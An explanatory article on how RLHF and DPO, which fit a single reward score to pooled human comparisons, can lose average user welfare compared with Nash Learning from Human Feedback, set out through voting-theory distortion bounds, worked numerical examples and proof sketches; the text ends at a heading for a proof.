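# How much welfare RLHF and DPO can lose compared with Nash Learning from Human Feedback

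## What do RLHF, DPO and Nash learning do with people's comparisons?

A large language model first learns to predict text. This makes it good at continuing documents but inconsistent at answering people, so developers train it further on human judgements. Usually they show someone a prompt and two candidate answers and record which answer the person prefers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for training a model on these choices. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) optimizes the same objective with a simpler procedure. Nash Learning from Human Feedback (NLHF) is a newer alternative that takes its objective from game theory.

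Someone who wants a blunt two-line reply and someone who wants every caveat will choose different answers, and neither is mistaken. RLHF and DPO still reduce everyone's choices to one score per answer. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much welfare users can lose on average as a result. In their mathematical model, the loss can be very large for RLHF and DPO, while NLHF has the best worst-case guarantee that any method can offer.

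### Users, utilities and noisy choices

Gölz and colleagues model one prompt at a time, with a finite list of possible answers. A policy assigns a probability to each answer, as a language model does for a given prompt. Every user has a utility u(x) between 0 and 1 for each answer x. The average utility of an answer is the mean of u(x) over all users. For example, if half the users value an answer at 0.9 and the other half at 0.3, its average utility is 0.6. The average utility of a policy is the mean of its answers' average utilities, weighted by the policy's probabilities.

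Training has no access to these numbers. What developers have is comparisons. They draw two answers from a sampling distribution μ, show them to a user and record the choice, which is noisy. The noise follows the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a user prefers x to y is

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, which equals one half when the two utilities are equal and approaches 1 as x's utility increases relative to the other's. The parameter β sets how much a given gap in utility counts. If a user picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is log 99, or about 4.6. At that value, the user picks the better answer 91% of the time when the gap is 0.5, but only 61% of the time when it is 0.1.

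Gölz and colleagues call β the "temperature", although a higher β means less randomness, the opposite of what a higher temperature normally means. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of this literature by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), uses the better name, "inverse temperature".

The win rate of x against y, written p(x ≻ y), is the share of the population's comparisons between the two that x wins. It is the average of the choice probabilities over all users. RLHF, DPO and NLHF all use the win rates in the data, but RLHF and DPO also depend on how often each pair was compared.

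### RLHF

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the usual pipeline. Developers first fine-tune the pre-trained model on good example answers. The result is the reference policy, π_ref, which is the starting model for the later steps.

Next they sample pairs of answers, collect people's choices and fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r(x). The fit is by maximum likelihood: it picks the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable, on the assumption that a single Bradley–Terry chooser made all of them. In symbols, it maximises the sum over all comparisons of

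log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

If there are only two answers and the first wins 60% of the time, the best-fitting gap between their scores is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. Only gaps matter, since adding a constant to every score changes none of the probabilities. The fitted gap is the same whether the 60% comes from one wavering person or from a population in which 60% firmly want the first answer and 40% firmly want the second.

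Then comes the reinforcement learning. The language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards higher scores while holding it near π_ref. Nearness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π_ref(x)).

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor. The divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the answers the trained model gives. If the starting model gives two answers half the time each, training it to always give one of them produces a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. If an answer starts with a probability of one in a thousand, training the model to always give it produces a divergence of log 1000, about 6.9. A tight limit on the divergence therefore makes it practically impossible to train the model to give some rare answers often.

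The limit is needed because the reward model is accurate only for the sort of answers it was trained on, as Rafailov and colleagues explain. Without the limit, the language model can also collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

In practice developers subtract a penalty, λ times the divergence, from the reward. Gölz and colleagues instead impose a hard limit τ, the KL constraint, so that they can compare a policy with the best one available inside the same limit. They show that the choice makes little difference: a policy that is optimal under the penalty is also optimal under a limit equal to the divergence it ended up with. The penalised version has a tidy solution,

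π(x) ∝ π_ref(x) · exp(r(x)/λ).

Each answer keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

### DPO

DPO runs that last formula backwards. If the trained policy is the starting policy reweighted by scores, then the two policies together reveal the scores:

r(x) = λ log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) + a constant.

The constant is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Rafailov and colleagues put this expression into the likelihood from RLHF's reward-fitting step and got an objective whose only unknown is the policy. Developers can maximise it directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes coming from the comparisons that the current policy gets most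 wrong.

DPO still uses a score, which is implicit in the ratio of the two policies. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO for a single Bradley–Terry chooser, but Gölz and colleagues showed that it also matches RLHF when the comparisons come from people who disagree, because the change of variables never assumes a single user. With the same λ, the two methods return the same policy. This result requires a language model flexible enough to represent any distribution over answers, which real networks only approximate. Under that assumption, any welfare loss possible with RLHF is also possible with DPO.

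### NLHF

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the score with a preference model, which takes two answers and returns the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. These probabilities don't have to be consistent with a single ranking of the answers.

The second step is a game between two players, each of whom picks a policy. Draw one answer from each policy, x from the first and y from the second. The first player's payoff is the win-rate margin

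M(x, y) = p(x ≻ y) − p(y ≻ x),

and the second player's payoff is the same number with the sign flipped. NLHF returns the policy whose average payoff is highest against the opponent that is worst for it. When both players use such a policy neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. In the version that Gölz and colleagues analyse, both players must also stay within divergence τ of π_ref.

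The game is symmetric, so its value is zero and neither side has an advantage at equilibrium. The NLHF policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every rival policy within the limit.

This game has too many possible answers to list, so Munos and colleagues approximate its solution. In their Nash-MD algorithm, the current model generates one answer and a blend of the current model and the starting model generates another. The reward is the preference model's probability that the first answer beats the second. They tested this on text summarisation, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, and one variant beat an RLHF baseline in about 60% of comparisons. They do not claim that this shows NLHF is better, since the two pipelines used different learned models and the experiment was small. The result is also weak evidence about average utility, because PaLM 2's judgments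 of summaries are not the utilities of a population of users.

### Three users and a cycle

The difference between a score and a game is easiest to see where majorities go round in a circle. Munos and colleagues give an example with three people and three answers. Here are its numbers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.25 |
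| User 2 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| User 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose first that everyone chooses without noise. Users 1 and 3 prefer A to B, users 2 and 3 prefer B to C, and users 1 and 2 prefer C to A. Each user has a consistent ranking, yet the group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle.

No reward score can reproduce this cycle, because the scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). If all pairs come up equally often, the best fit gives the three answers the same score, so it predicts even odds for comparisons that actually split two to one. Because the scores are equal, penalised RLHF leaves the model at π_ref.

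If μ instead draws A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, more of the comparisons are against A. The fit ranks answers by the share of their comparisons that they win (the Borda rule in voting), so C, which usually beats A, moves to the top, and B, which usually loses to A, drops to the bottom. RLHF now favours C, although people's preferences haven't changed. More generally, Munos and colleagues prove that whenever no Bradley–Terry score fits the population's preferences exactly, the fitted scores depend on which answers people happened to see. With unlimited data, a preference model avoids this dependence because it estimates each pair separately.

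The Nash policy without a KL limit gives each answer a third of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, it ties when it draws A, wins a third of the time when it draws B and wins two thirds of the time when it draws C. Its average win rate is therefore one half, counting a tie as half a win, and it is the same against B, C or any mixture of the three answers. A policy that always gave A would lose two thirds of its comparisons with one that always gave C.

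Munos and colleagues also describe a population of three types, in almost equal numbers, whose preferences again form a cycle. If one type is slightly rarer than the others, pure reward maximisation always gives the same answer, but if that type becomes slightly more common, the policy switches entirely to a different answer. The Nash probabilities stay near one third throughout. A KL penalty would make RLHF's switch more gradual, but the answers' scores would still change order at the same point.

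They take this to suggest that the Nash policy better reflects the diversity of people's preferences. That may be true, but it is a claim about representation, and we can't infer from it how well off users are. The bottom row of the table is 0.5 all three times, so every policy, Nash or otherwise, gives these three people an average utility of 0.5. The cycle therefore doesn't lower their average utility.

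Noise also weakens the cycle. With β at log 99, each majority's favourite wins only 50.7% of comparisons instead of 66.7%. In every contest, the two users in the majority prefer its favourite by 0.125 in utility each, while the dissenter prefers the other option by 0.25. Unlike noiseless votes, noisy choices reflect this difference in strength. Bradley–Terry comparisons therefore carry some information about how much people care, which is part of what makes it possible for a method to do well on average utility.

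RLHF and DPO optimise the model for what Gölz and colleagues call a "mythical user", an imaginary person whose utilities best explain the pooled choices. With equal sampling, the mythical user for the table is indifferent between all three answers, but none of the three real users is. Gölz and colleagues use a measure called distortion to assess how well a method serves real users in populations where some answers are better on average than others. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best average utility a policy could have achieved and the average utility the method delivers.

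## How is the welfare loss measured?

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, a detailed one and a short one. Forty per cent of users need the detail, and value the detailed answer at 0.9 and the short one at 0. The other 60% mildly prefer brevity, and value the detailed answer at 0.4 and the short one at 0.5. The average utility is then 0.6 for the detailed answer and 0.3 for the short one. The starting model gives the detailed answer 10% of the time, and developers train it under a KL limit of 0.51. The highest average utility it can reach within that limit is 0.45, by giving the detailed answer 50% of the time.

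If people choose with almost no noise, the short answer wins nearly 60% of comparisons. RLHF and NLHF would both train the model to give the short answer every time. The limit allows this because the model already gave that answer 90% of the time. Users then get 0.3 on average when they could have had 0.45, a ratio of 1.5.

Distortion is the largest such ratio that can arise. Gölz and colleagues define it, for a method f, as

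dist(f) = sup over 𝒟, π_ref, τ of limsup (n → ∞) [ max over π in B_τ(π_ref) of AvgUtil(π) ] / AvgUtil_n(f).

Here 𝒟 is the population, described by how utilities are distributed among users, and B_τ(π_ref) is the "KL ball", the set of policies within divergence τ of the starting model. The denominator is the average utility that the method delivers after n users have supplied comparisons, averaged over the random draw of those comparisons. The supremum takes the worst case over populations, starting models and divergence limits, with β and the sampling distribution μ held fixed. The ratio of 1.5 above therefore shows only that neither method can have a distortion below 1.5 when choices are that reliable.

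Letting n go to infinity removes sampling error, so any remaining loss comes either from information missing from the comparisons or from how the method uses them. For a finite number of comparisons, Gölz and colleagues' guarantees subtract an error term that shrinks roughly as 1/√n.

### Why the benchmark stays inside the KL limit

The benchmark is the best policy within the limit on distance from the starting model, so someone who knows the utilities can in principle always score 1. Comparing the trained model with the best answer outright, which is worth 0.6 in the example, would be simpler, but even the best policy within the limit would then score 0.6/0.45, or 1.33. Scores measured this way would combine the welfare lost by staying near the starting model, which developers chose to accept, with the welfare lost by learning from comparisons.

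A benchmark that moved with the output would be worse. Suppose we compared each trained model with the best policy that had moved no further than it did. A method that ignored the data and returned the starting model would have a divergence of zero, and the only policy with a divergence of zero is the starting model. The method would be compared with itself and get a perfect 1, as Gölz and colleagues point out. Against the fixed benchmark it scores 0.45/0.33, about 1.36, because the untouched model delivers 0.33. (This still beats the 1.5 from training in the wrong direction.)

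When training uses a penalty, nobody sets τ in advance. The guarantee that Gölz and colleagues derive for penalised NLHF compares the trained policy with policies that moved no further than it did, so the benchmark changes with the trained policy. If the penalty is so heavy that the model hardly changes, the guarantee still holds but is of very little use.

### Rankings without intensity

The measure, distortion, comes from voting theory. In *The distortion of cardinal preferences in voting*, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2006) noted that a software agent usually has an exact utility for each candidate, but an election uses only the agent's ranking of them. For a setting with no starting model and no noise, they defined a voting rule's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best candidate's total utility to the winner's, over all utilities consistent with the rankings.

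*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the first 15 years of this work, gives the simplest case. Half the voters prefer a to b and half prefer b to a. The rankings don't favor either option, so suppose the rule elects a. Rankings also don't record how strongly people prefer one option to the other, so a's supporters may be nearly indifferent, valuing both options at about 0.5, while b's supporters value b at 1 and a at 0. Then the average utility is about 0.25 for a and about 0.75 for b, a ratio of 3.

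The ratio gets worse with more options. Most of the classical results assume that each voter's utilities are non-negative and add up to 1, so that nobody counts for more by having larger numbers. Even so, the Borda rule has infinite distortion. Suppose there are four options, A, B, C and D. A third of voters put A first, a third B and a third D, and everyone puts C second. Two thirds of voters prefer C to each rival, which makes C the Borda winner. If every voter cares only about their favourite, C is worth nothing to anyone, while A is worth 1/3 on average. C also beats every other option by majority, so any rule that always elects such a winner has infinite distortion too.

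Plurality, which elects the option with the most first places, does better. With ten options, at least 10% of voters put the winner first. Each of them values it at 0.1 or more, because ten utilities that are all below 0.1 can't add up to 1. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 0.01. No option can average more than 1, so the ratio is at most 100. For m options, the same argument gives an upper bound of m². According to Anshelevich and colleagues, no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio of lower order than m².

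In *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues studied rules that pick the winner at random, with probabilities that depend on the rankings. They proved that for some rankings, every such rule has a distortion of at least order √m, and they designed a rule that nearly matches this bound.

Ten equal blocs of voters, each with a different favourite among 100 options, illustrate the obstacle. A rule has to give at least one of those favourites a probability of 10% or less. Suppose that this option's supporters value it at 1 and everything else at 0, while everyone else values all 100 options at 0.01. The option's average utility is 0.109 and every other option's is 0.009. The rule's average utility is therefore at most 0.019, and the ratio of the best option's average utility to the rule's is at least 5.7.

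For a language model, m is the number of possible answers to a prompt, and there are too many to list. In *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026) remark that bounds which grow with m have "little bite" in this setting, and they avoid the problem by assuming that utilities are linear in a limited number of features. The older and more popular way to avoid it is to assume that utilities come from distances.

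### Metric distortion

In this version, voters and candidates are points in a space, and the distance between a voter and a candidate measures how bad the candidate is for that voter. Voters rank nearer candidates higher. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the winner's average distance from the voters to the lowest average distance of any candidate. Distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, which means that going from one point to another through a third is never shorter than going directly.

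The triangle inequality brings distortion down to small constants. Anshelevich and colleagues report that no deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3 and that some rules achieve exactly 3. Copeland's rule, which elects the candidate with the most majority victories, achieves 5. For random rules, *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) lowered the upper bound from 2.753 to 2.5, while the best known lower bound is about 2.11. Ye's rule draws its winner half of the time from a maximal lottery, which NLHF computes when there is no KL limit, and half of the time from a lottery in which voters gradually veto the candidates they like least. A maximal lottery on its own guarantees only a distortion of 3.

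The distance assumption rules out cases where two people are both happy with one answer but disagree completely about another. Say Ana is happy with a solution in either Python or Rust, so she is at distance 0.1 from both. If Ben is also at distance 0.1 from the Python solution, he can be at most 0.3 from the Rust one, which is the sum of the distances from Ben to the Python solution, from there to Ana, and from Ana to the Rust solution. But Ben may not know any Rust, which would make that solution useless to him. Gölz and colleagues reject the assumption because people often disagree in this way.

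The size of the loss also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio of costs or of utilities. If cost is 1 minus utility, answers with utilities of 0.9 and 0.8 have costs of 0.1 and 0.2. The cost ratio is then 2, but the utility ratio is only 1.125.

Goyal and Sarmasarkar (2024), in *Metric Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, added noise to the metric model. In their main example, a voter ranks A above B with probability

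1 / (1 + (d_A/d_B)^θ),

where d_A and d_B are the voter's distances to the two candidates and θ sets how reliable the voter is. With θ at 2, a voter ranks a candidate above one twice as far away 80% of the time. Only the ratio of distances matters, whereas in Gölz and colleagues' model it is the difference in utilities, multiplied by β. With many voters and θ at 2, the results for m candidates are:

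| Rule | Distortion without noise | Distortion with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Random dictator (a random voter's favourite) | 3 | at least order √m |
| Plurality Veto (voters take turns striking out candidates) | 3 | at least order m^(1/3) |
| Copeland | 5 | at most 2 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | bounded by a constant |

The ranking of the voting rules nearly reverses. Random dictator and Plurality Veto use only the extremes of each voter's ranking, and when there are many poor candidates, noise is quite likely to put one of them at the top of some voter's list. Copeland and Borda use all the pairwise comparisons, so noise averages out across voters and the totals reflect the strength of their preferences. Borda's improvement fades as voters become more reliable. Above θ = 2, its distortion grows as m^(1−2/θ), which approaches the noiseless result as θ increases.

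### What noisy choices reveal

Voters can reduce distortion further by randomizing their votes. *Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010) considers machines such as a team of Mars rovers choosing among a million joint plans. Reporting a full set of utilities would take each rover about 20 million bits, while a single vote takes 20. The paper shows that with m plans, any deterministic rule for turning utilities into a plurality vote has distortion of at least order m². But if each rover votes at random with probabilities equal to its utilities, it votes for a plan it values at 0.3 30% of the time. Each plan's expected number of votes then equals its total utility, and the distortion approaches 1 when there are many more rovers than plans.

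Nobody tells users to choose like this, but Bradley–Terry noise has some of the same effect. In the example of the detailed and short answers, if β is log 99, the 40% of users who need the detail choose the detailed answer 98% of the time, and the others, who hardly mind, choose it 39% of the time. The detailed answer then wins 63% of comparisons instead of 40%, so both RLHF and NLHF move the model in the right direction. With the same noise, the four-option election no longer has a bad Borda winner. Two thirds of voters see no difference between A and C and choose at random, while A's supporters almost always pick A, so C loses to A by 34% to 66%.

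The signal is imperfect because the logistic curve flattens. At the same β, a utility gap of 0.5 raises the chance of choosing the better answer from 50% to 91%, and doubling the gap adds only another 8 points. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they should, and Gölz and colleagues prove that this makes some welfare loss unavoidable. A higher β flattens the curve sooner and brings choices closer to plain rankings, so their bounds on the loss grow with β, but they don't depend on m. The bounds require utilities to lie between 0 and 1 but not to add up to 1, because someone with tiny utilities for everything chooses almost at random here, whereas their vote would count fully in a noiseless election.

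The amount of data required still depends on the number of answers. The error term in the guarantee for NLHF depends on how often the sampling distribution draws the rarest answer, which with m answers is at most 1/m of the time. For the guarantee to be useful, the number of comparisons has to grow at least as fast as m², which is infeasible if each possible answer counts separately. Real systems rely on a learned model to generalize preferences from one answer to similar ones, and the theorem doesn't cover that step.

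Goyal and Sarmasarkar warn that too much randomness can destroy useful information. In Gölz and colleagues' model, this problem appears only when data are finite. As choices become noisier (β falls towards 0), the best guaranteed distortion falls towards 1, but the error term grows as 1/β, so detecting what people want takes many more comparisons.

### How a developer should read the ratio

A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had. The size of that loss depends on how good the best policy is. If the best policy gives an average utility of 0.9, users lose 0.45, but if it gives 0.02, they lose only 0.01. A developer deciding whether a better method is worth the expense needs to know this difference as well as the ratio.

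The ratio also depends on where zero lies. Adding 0.1 to every user's utility for both the detailed and the short answer changes nobody's choices, since Bradley–Terry choices depend only on the gaps between utilities. The absolute loss in the noiseless case remains 0.15, but the ratio drops from 1.5 to 0.55/0.4, about 1.38. A developer can't determine which ratio is right from any number of comparisons. To take either literally, the developer has to decide what a utility of zero means, for instance that an answer is worth nothing to the person who asked.

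Worst-case distortion can mislead about typical losses. Boutilier and colleagues also studied voters whose utilities are drawn independently from a uniform distribution. Borda has the highest expected welfare for these voters, even though its worst-case distortion is infinite. In experiments on simulated voters and on a real data set, Borda's expected distortion was very low. Plurality achieves the best order of worst-case distortion among deterministic rules, but Gölz and colleagues note that social choice theorists widely disregard it.

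A low upper bound on the welfare loss is useful to a developer who knows nothing about users' utilities, because it holds whatever those utilities are. A high lower bound proves that a large welfare loss is possible, but not that it is common. Finding out how common it is requires data on how much people value the answers, which comparisons provide only in part.

A developer who already has comparison data can use a narrower measure. Halpern and colleagues define distortion for a given set of win rates as the worst ratio over only the populations that could have produced them, which can be much lower than the worst ratio over all populations. Boutilier and colleagues apply the same idea to rankings and give an efficient algorithm for finding the randomized rule with the lowest distortion on any given set of rankings. However, Halpern and colleagues' measure has no KL limit and compares the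 policy with the best answer overall. For a model trained to stay near its starting point, the measured loss would therefore include the welfare lost by staying near it.

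## Why can no method guarantee the best average from comparisons alone?

If one person compared the same answers many times, with independent noise each time, a developer could work out the utility gaps between the answers from that person's win rates and pick the best one. This is possible because each utility gap corresponds to a different choice probability under the Bradley–Terry model.

When comparisons come from a population, the developer sees only the average of many people's choice probabilities. That average would be enough to identify the answer with the highest average utility if each person's choice probability rose linearly with the utility gap. For example, if each person chose x over y with probability 1/2 + (u(x) − u(y))/2, the win rate of x against y would be one half plus half the difference in their average utilities. The answer with the highest average utility would then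 win at least half of its comparisons against any other answer.

The logistic curve isn't straight, however. Halpern and colleagues point out that with any non-linear curve, two populations can produce identical win rates but differ in average utility, even when there are only two answers. With β = log 99, for example, a 50% win rate could arise because everyone is indifferent. It could also arise because 18.7% of users value the first answer at 1 and the second at 0, while the rest value the first at 0 and the second at 0.1. The average utility is then 0.187 for the first answer and 0.081 for the second. If the two answers swap roles, the second is better by the same amount and the win rate is still 50%.

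### From win rates to average utilities

Gölz and colleagues measure how misleading a win rate can be by trapping the logistic curve between two straight lines. The first is the tangent at 0, which has slope L = 1/4. The second is the chord, which joins the point on the curve at 0 to the point at β, and has slope

ℓ_β = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

The chord stops at β because utilities lie between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1. To the right of 0 the curve gets steadily flatter, which keeps it below the tangent and above the chord:

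ℓ_β · t ≤ σ(t) − 1/2 ≤ L · t, for t between 0 and β.

For example, when β is log 99, a user with a utility gap of 0.5 picks the better answer about 91% of the time, which is 41 percentage points above 50%. The chord gives 24.5 points and the tangent gives 57. The curve to the left of 0 is the right side rotated by 180 degrees, so there the chord lies above the curve and the tangent lies below it.

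Users who prefer x are on the right of the curve and users who prefer y are on the left. To average over both, we need one linear expression that works for everyone:

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))) − 1/2 ≤ β(L · u(x) − ℓ_β · u(y)).

For a user who prefers x, the tangent bounds the left-hand side above by βL(u(x) − u(y)). Replacing L with the smaller slope ℓ_β in front of u(y) can only raise this bound, because utilities are not negative. For a user who prefers y, the chord bounds the left-hand side above by βℓ_β(u(x) − u(y)), and replacing ℓ_β with L in front of u(x) can only raise this bound for the same reason.

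Because the right-hand side is linear, averaging it over users turns individual utilities into average utilities:

p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β(L · AvgUtil(x) − ℓ_β · AvgUtil(y)).

Swapping x and y gives the lower bound:

p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≥ β(ℓ_β · AvgUtil(x) − L · AvgUtil(y)).

This pair of inequalities is the linearisation lemma. (Anyone checking the original should follow the lemma and its proof, because the discussion leading up to it has the two bounds the wrong way round.)

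For many populations, the lemma gives only loose bounds. In the earlier example of a detailed and a short answer, with average utilities of 0.6 and 0.3, it puts the detailed answer's win rate between 45% and 104%, while the actual rate is 63%.

The lemma is more useful for inferring average utilities from a win rate than the reverse. If x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, the left-hand side of the upper bound is at least zero, so L · AvgUtil(x) must be at least ℓ_β · AvgUtil(y). This means y's average utility is at most L/ℓ_β times x's. The same bound applies when y is the best answer, so any answer that wins at least half of its comparisons with the best one has an average utility within a factor of L/ℓ_β of the best.

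### How large is the factor?

Substituting the formula for the logistic curve gives

L/ℓ_β = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | L/ℓ_β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 4.6 (log 99) | 99% | 2.34 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The factor approaches 1 as β falls towards 0, because very noisy choosers' probabilities stay in the middle of the curve, which is almost straight. For large β, the factor is close to β/2. Nobody has measured β for users of language models in this setting. Gölz and colleagues use β = log 99 as an illustration and consider the resulting factor of 2.34 a reasonable worst-case guarantee.

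The factor also measures how much more weight small preferences get than large ones. For example, with β still at log 99, one user might value answer a at 1 and answer b at 0, while 100 others each value b at 0.01 and a at 0. Each side has a total utility of 1 at stake. The single user's chance of choosing a is 0.49 above one half. Each of the other users' chance of choosing b is only 0.0115 above one half, but this adds up to 1.15 across all 100. Their mild preferences therefore count 2.34 times as much as the one strong preference.

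### A population that looks like coin flips

To balance 100 of these mild users, a population needs 2.34 users with the strong preference, or 2.29% of the total. Gölz and colleagues build their worst case from this balance. There are m answers, one of which, a, is special:

| | Share of users | Value of a | Value of every other answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 2.29% | 1 | 0 |
| Mild preference | 97.71% | 0 | 0.01 |

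Out of 10,000 users, 229 strongly prefer a, and about 227 of them would choose it over any given rival. The other 9,771 lean very slightly against a and choose it 48.9% of the time, which adds 4,773. That makes 5,000, a win rate of one half. Comparisons between two of the other answers are also even, because nobody prefers either. Yet a has an average utility of 0.0229 and every other answer has 0.0098, so a is 2.34 times as good.

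More generally, if the mild users value the other answers at ε, the share of users with the strong preference has to be

(σ(βε) − 1/2) / (σ(β) + σ(βε) − 1).

As ε shrinks towards 0, the ratio of a's average utility to that of the other answers rises towards L/ℓ_β. The lemma's upper bound is tight for this type of population. Users who slightly prefer another answer to a are at the point where the curve meets its tangent, and users who strongly prefer a are at the far end, where the curve meets the chord.

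The stakes in this example are tiny, since choosing the wrong answer costs users only 0.013 on average. With β still at log 99, larger values of ε give a slightly smaller ratio but a much larger loss:

| Mild users' value for the other answers (ε) | Share with the strong preference | Average utility of a | Average utility of each other answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 0.023 | 0.010 | 2.34 |
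| 0.1 | 18.7% | 0.187 | 0.081 | 2.30 |
| 0.3 | 37.9% | 0.379 | 0.186 | 2.03 |
| 0.5 | 45.5% | 0.455 | 0.273 | 1.67 |

In the third row, users lose 0.19 on average if the developer fails to choose *a*, almost a fifth of the scale. So the problem also occurs on prompts where more than a few people care about the answer.

### Why no method can find the best answer

If each user supplies one comparison, the result is a fair coin flip whichever pair the developer asks about. Suppose there are m versions of the population, each with a different answer in the role of a. All m versions produce the same coin flips, so a method must give each answer the same probability in every version. The probabilities of the m answers sum to 1, so at least one answer gets a probability of 1/m or less. In the version where that answer has the role of a, the method almost always gives users something worse.

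Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, write out how the loss depends on m. If r is the average utility of an ordinary answer divided by that of the special one, the method delivers at most

r + (1 − r)/m

of the best average utility. Here r is about 0.43. With only two answers, a method can choose at random and find the better one half the time, so this population forces a ratio of just 1.40. With 10 answers the ratio is at least 2.07, and with 100 it is at least 2.31. It approaches 2.34 as the number of answers grows. Language models can give a huge number of different answers to most prompts, so the limit is the relevant case, although real answers are rarely as interchangeable as the ordinary ones in this example.

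Gölz and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that, for any β above 0, no method can guarantee a distortion below L/ℓ_β when each user provides one comparison and the number of answers is large. This holds even for methods that randomise, have unlimited computing power or know β exactly. The researchers note that earlier work had found that the best policy can be impossible to determine when the model of noisy choice is unknown. Here, disagreement between users is enough to make it impossible, even though the developer knows the model.

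More data don't help, because every win rate is one half whichever answer is the special one. A million users would only make the developer very confident of those win rates. If people answer independently and only once, the win rates are all that the comparisons can reveal about the population. Brodkey and colleagues show that the bound holds at every sample size, even if the developer uses earlier results to choose the next pair. It also holds if the developer knows other facts about each user, as long as those facts are unrelated to what users value.

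The KL constraint has no effect in this proof. The starting model gives all m answers equally often, and τ is log m, which is just large enough to allow any policy. The bound applies to alignment methods in general because distortion is the worst case over starting models and KL limits, but users don't necessarily lose this much under every limit. If τ is 0, for example, the trained model must be the same as the starting model, so the ratio is 1 whatever users want.

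NLHF's guarantee matches the bound exactly, so no better proof could raise it.

### If each user makes several comparisons

The assumption of one comparison per user is fairly realistic. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a dataset from January 2024 in which 90,000 users cast 240,000 votes, fewer than three each on average. Gölz and colleagues' model concerns a single prompt, and a user who cast two or three votes probably cast them on different prompts.

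Still, a developer could pay each person to answer more than one question about the same prompt, and then the coin flips would no longer be independent. In the population with 2.29% strong preferences, each user could compare a with two different rivals. Users with the strong preference have a 98% chance of choosing a both times, while the others have a chance of about 24%. If the noise in each person's two choices is independent, 25.6% of all users choose a twice, compared with 25.0% for any other answer. With enough users, a method could use this difference to identify which answer some users strongly prefer.

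It might not be able to use that answer, though. Consider the reverse population, in which 2.29% of users value a at 0 and everything else at 1, while the rest value a at 0.01 and everything else at 0. Now a is the worst answer, but 25.6% of users again choose it twice, and every other pair of choices is as likely as before. The two populations give different results only with a third comparison, when 13.6% of users choose a all three times in the original population and 13.1% do in the reverse one. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can identify the whole population, but only under extra assumptions about the structure of preferences.

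Since correlations like these can reveal *a*, Gölz and colleagues prove a weaker result for two or more comparisons per user. It applies to any method that gives a probability of at most 1/m to an answer that loses to every other answer by majority. Voting theorists call such an option a Condorcet loser, and refusing to elect one seems like a minimal requirement for a sensible voting rule.

The proof changes the population slightly, raising the mild users' value for the other answers from 0.01 to 0.0101. Answer a then wins only 49.99% of its comparisons with each rival, so with enough data it is identified as a Condorcet loser. A method that satisfies the condition will almost never choose it, however many comparisons each user makes, even though its average utility is still 2.32 times that of any other answer. Gölz and colleagues recover the same bound, L/ℓ_β, by shrinking the change and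 the mild users' utilities together.

The paper also shows that another common requirement has the same effect. This requirement says that a method must give a probability of at least 1 − 1/m to any answer that beats all the others by majority. Raising the mild users' value for just one ordinary answer is enough to make that answer narrowly beat every other, so the method can give a a probability of at most 1/m.

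The Borda rule and maximal lotteries both meet the condition on Condorcet losers. RLHF and DPO reduce to the Borda rule when there is no KL constraint, and NLHF reduces to a maximal lottery, so the bound applies to all three methods however many questions each person answers. To get below the bound, a developer would need both repeated comparisons and a method that uses each person's choices together. That method would sometimes have to pick an answer that loses to every alternative.

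## How does Nash learning reach the lowest guaranteed loss?

If a policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy, its average utility is within a factor of L/ℓ_β of the best policy's. With β at log 99, the factor is 2.34. A developer who has only win rates can't tell which policy is best. NLHF therefore looks for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons, on average, against every policy within the KL limit. The best policy is one of these, so the developer doesn't need to identify it.

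Gölz and colleagues use this idea to give a short proof (Theorem 7) that NLHF's distortion is at most L/ℓ_β. No method can guarantee lower distortion if each user makes one comparison.

### The proof

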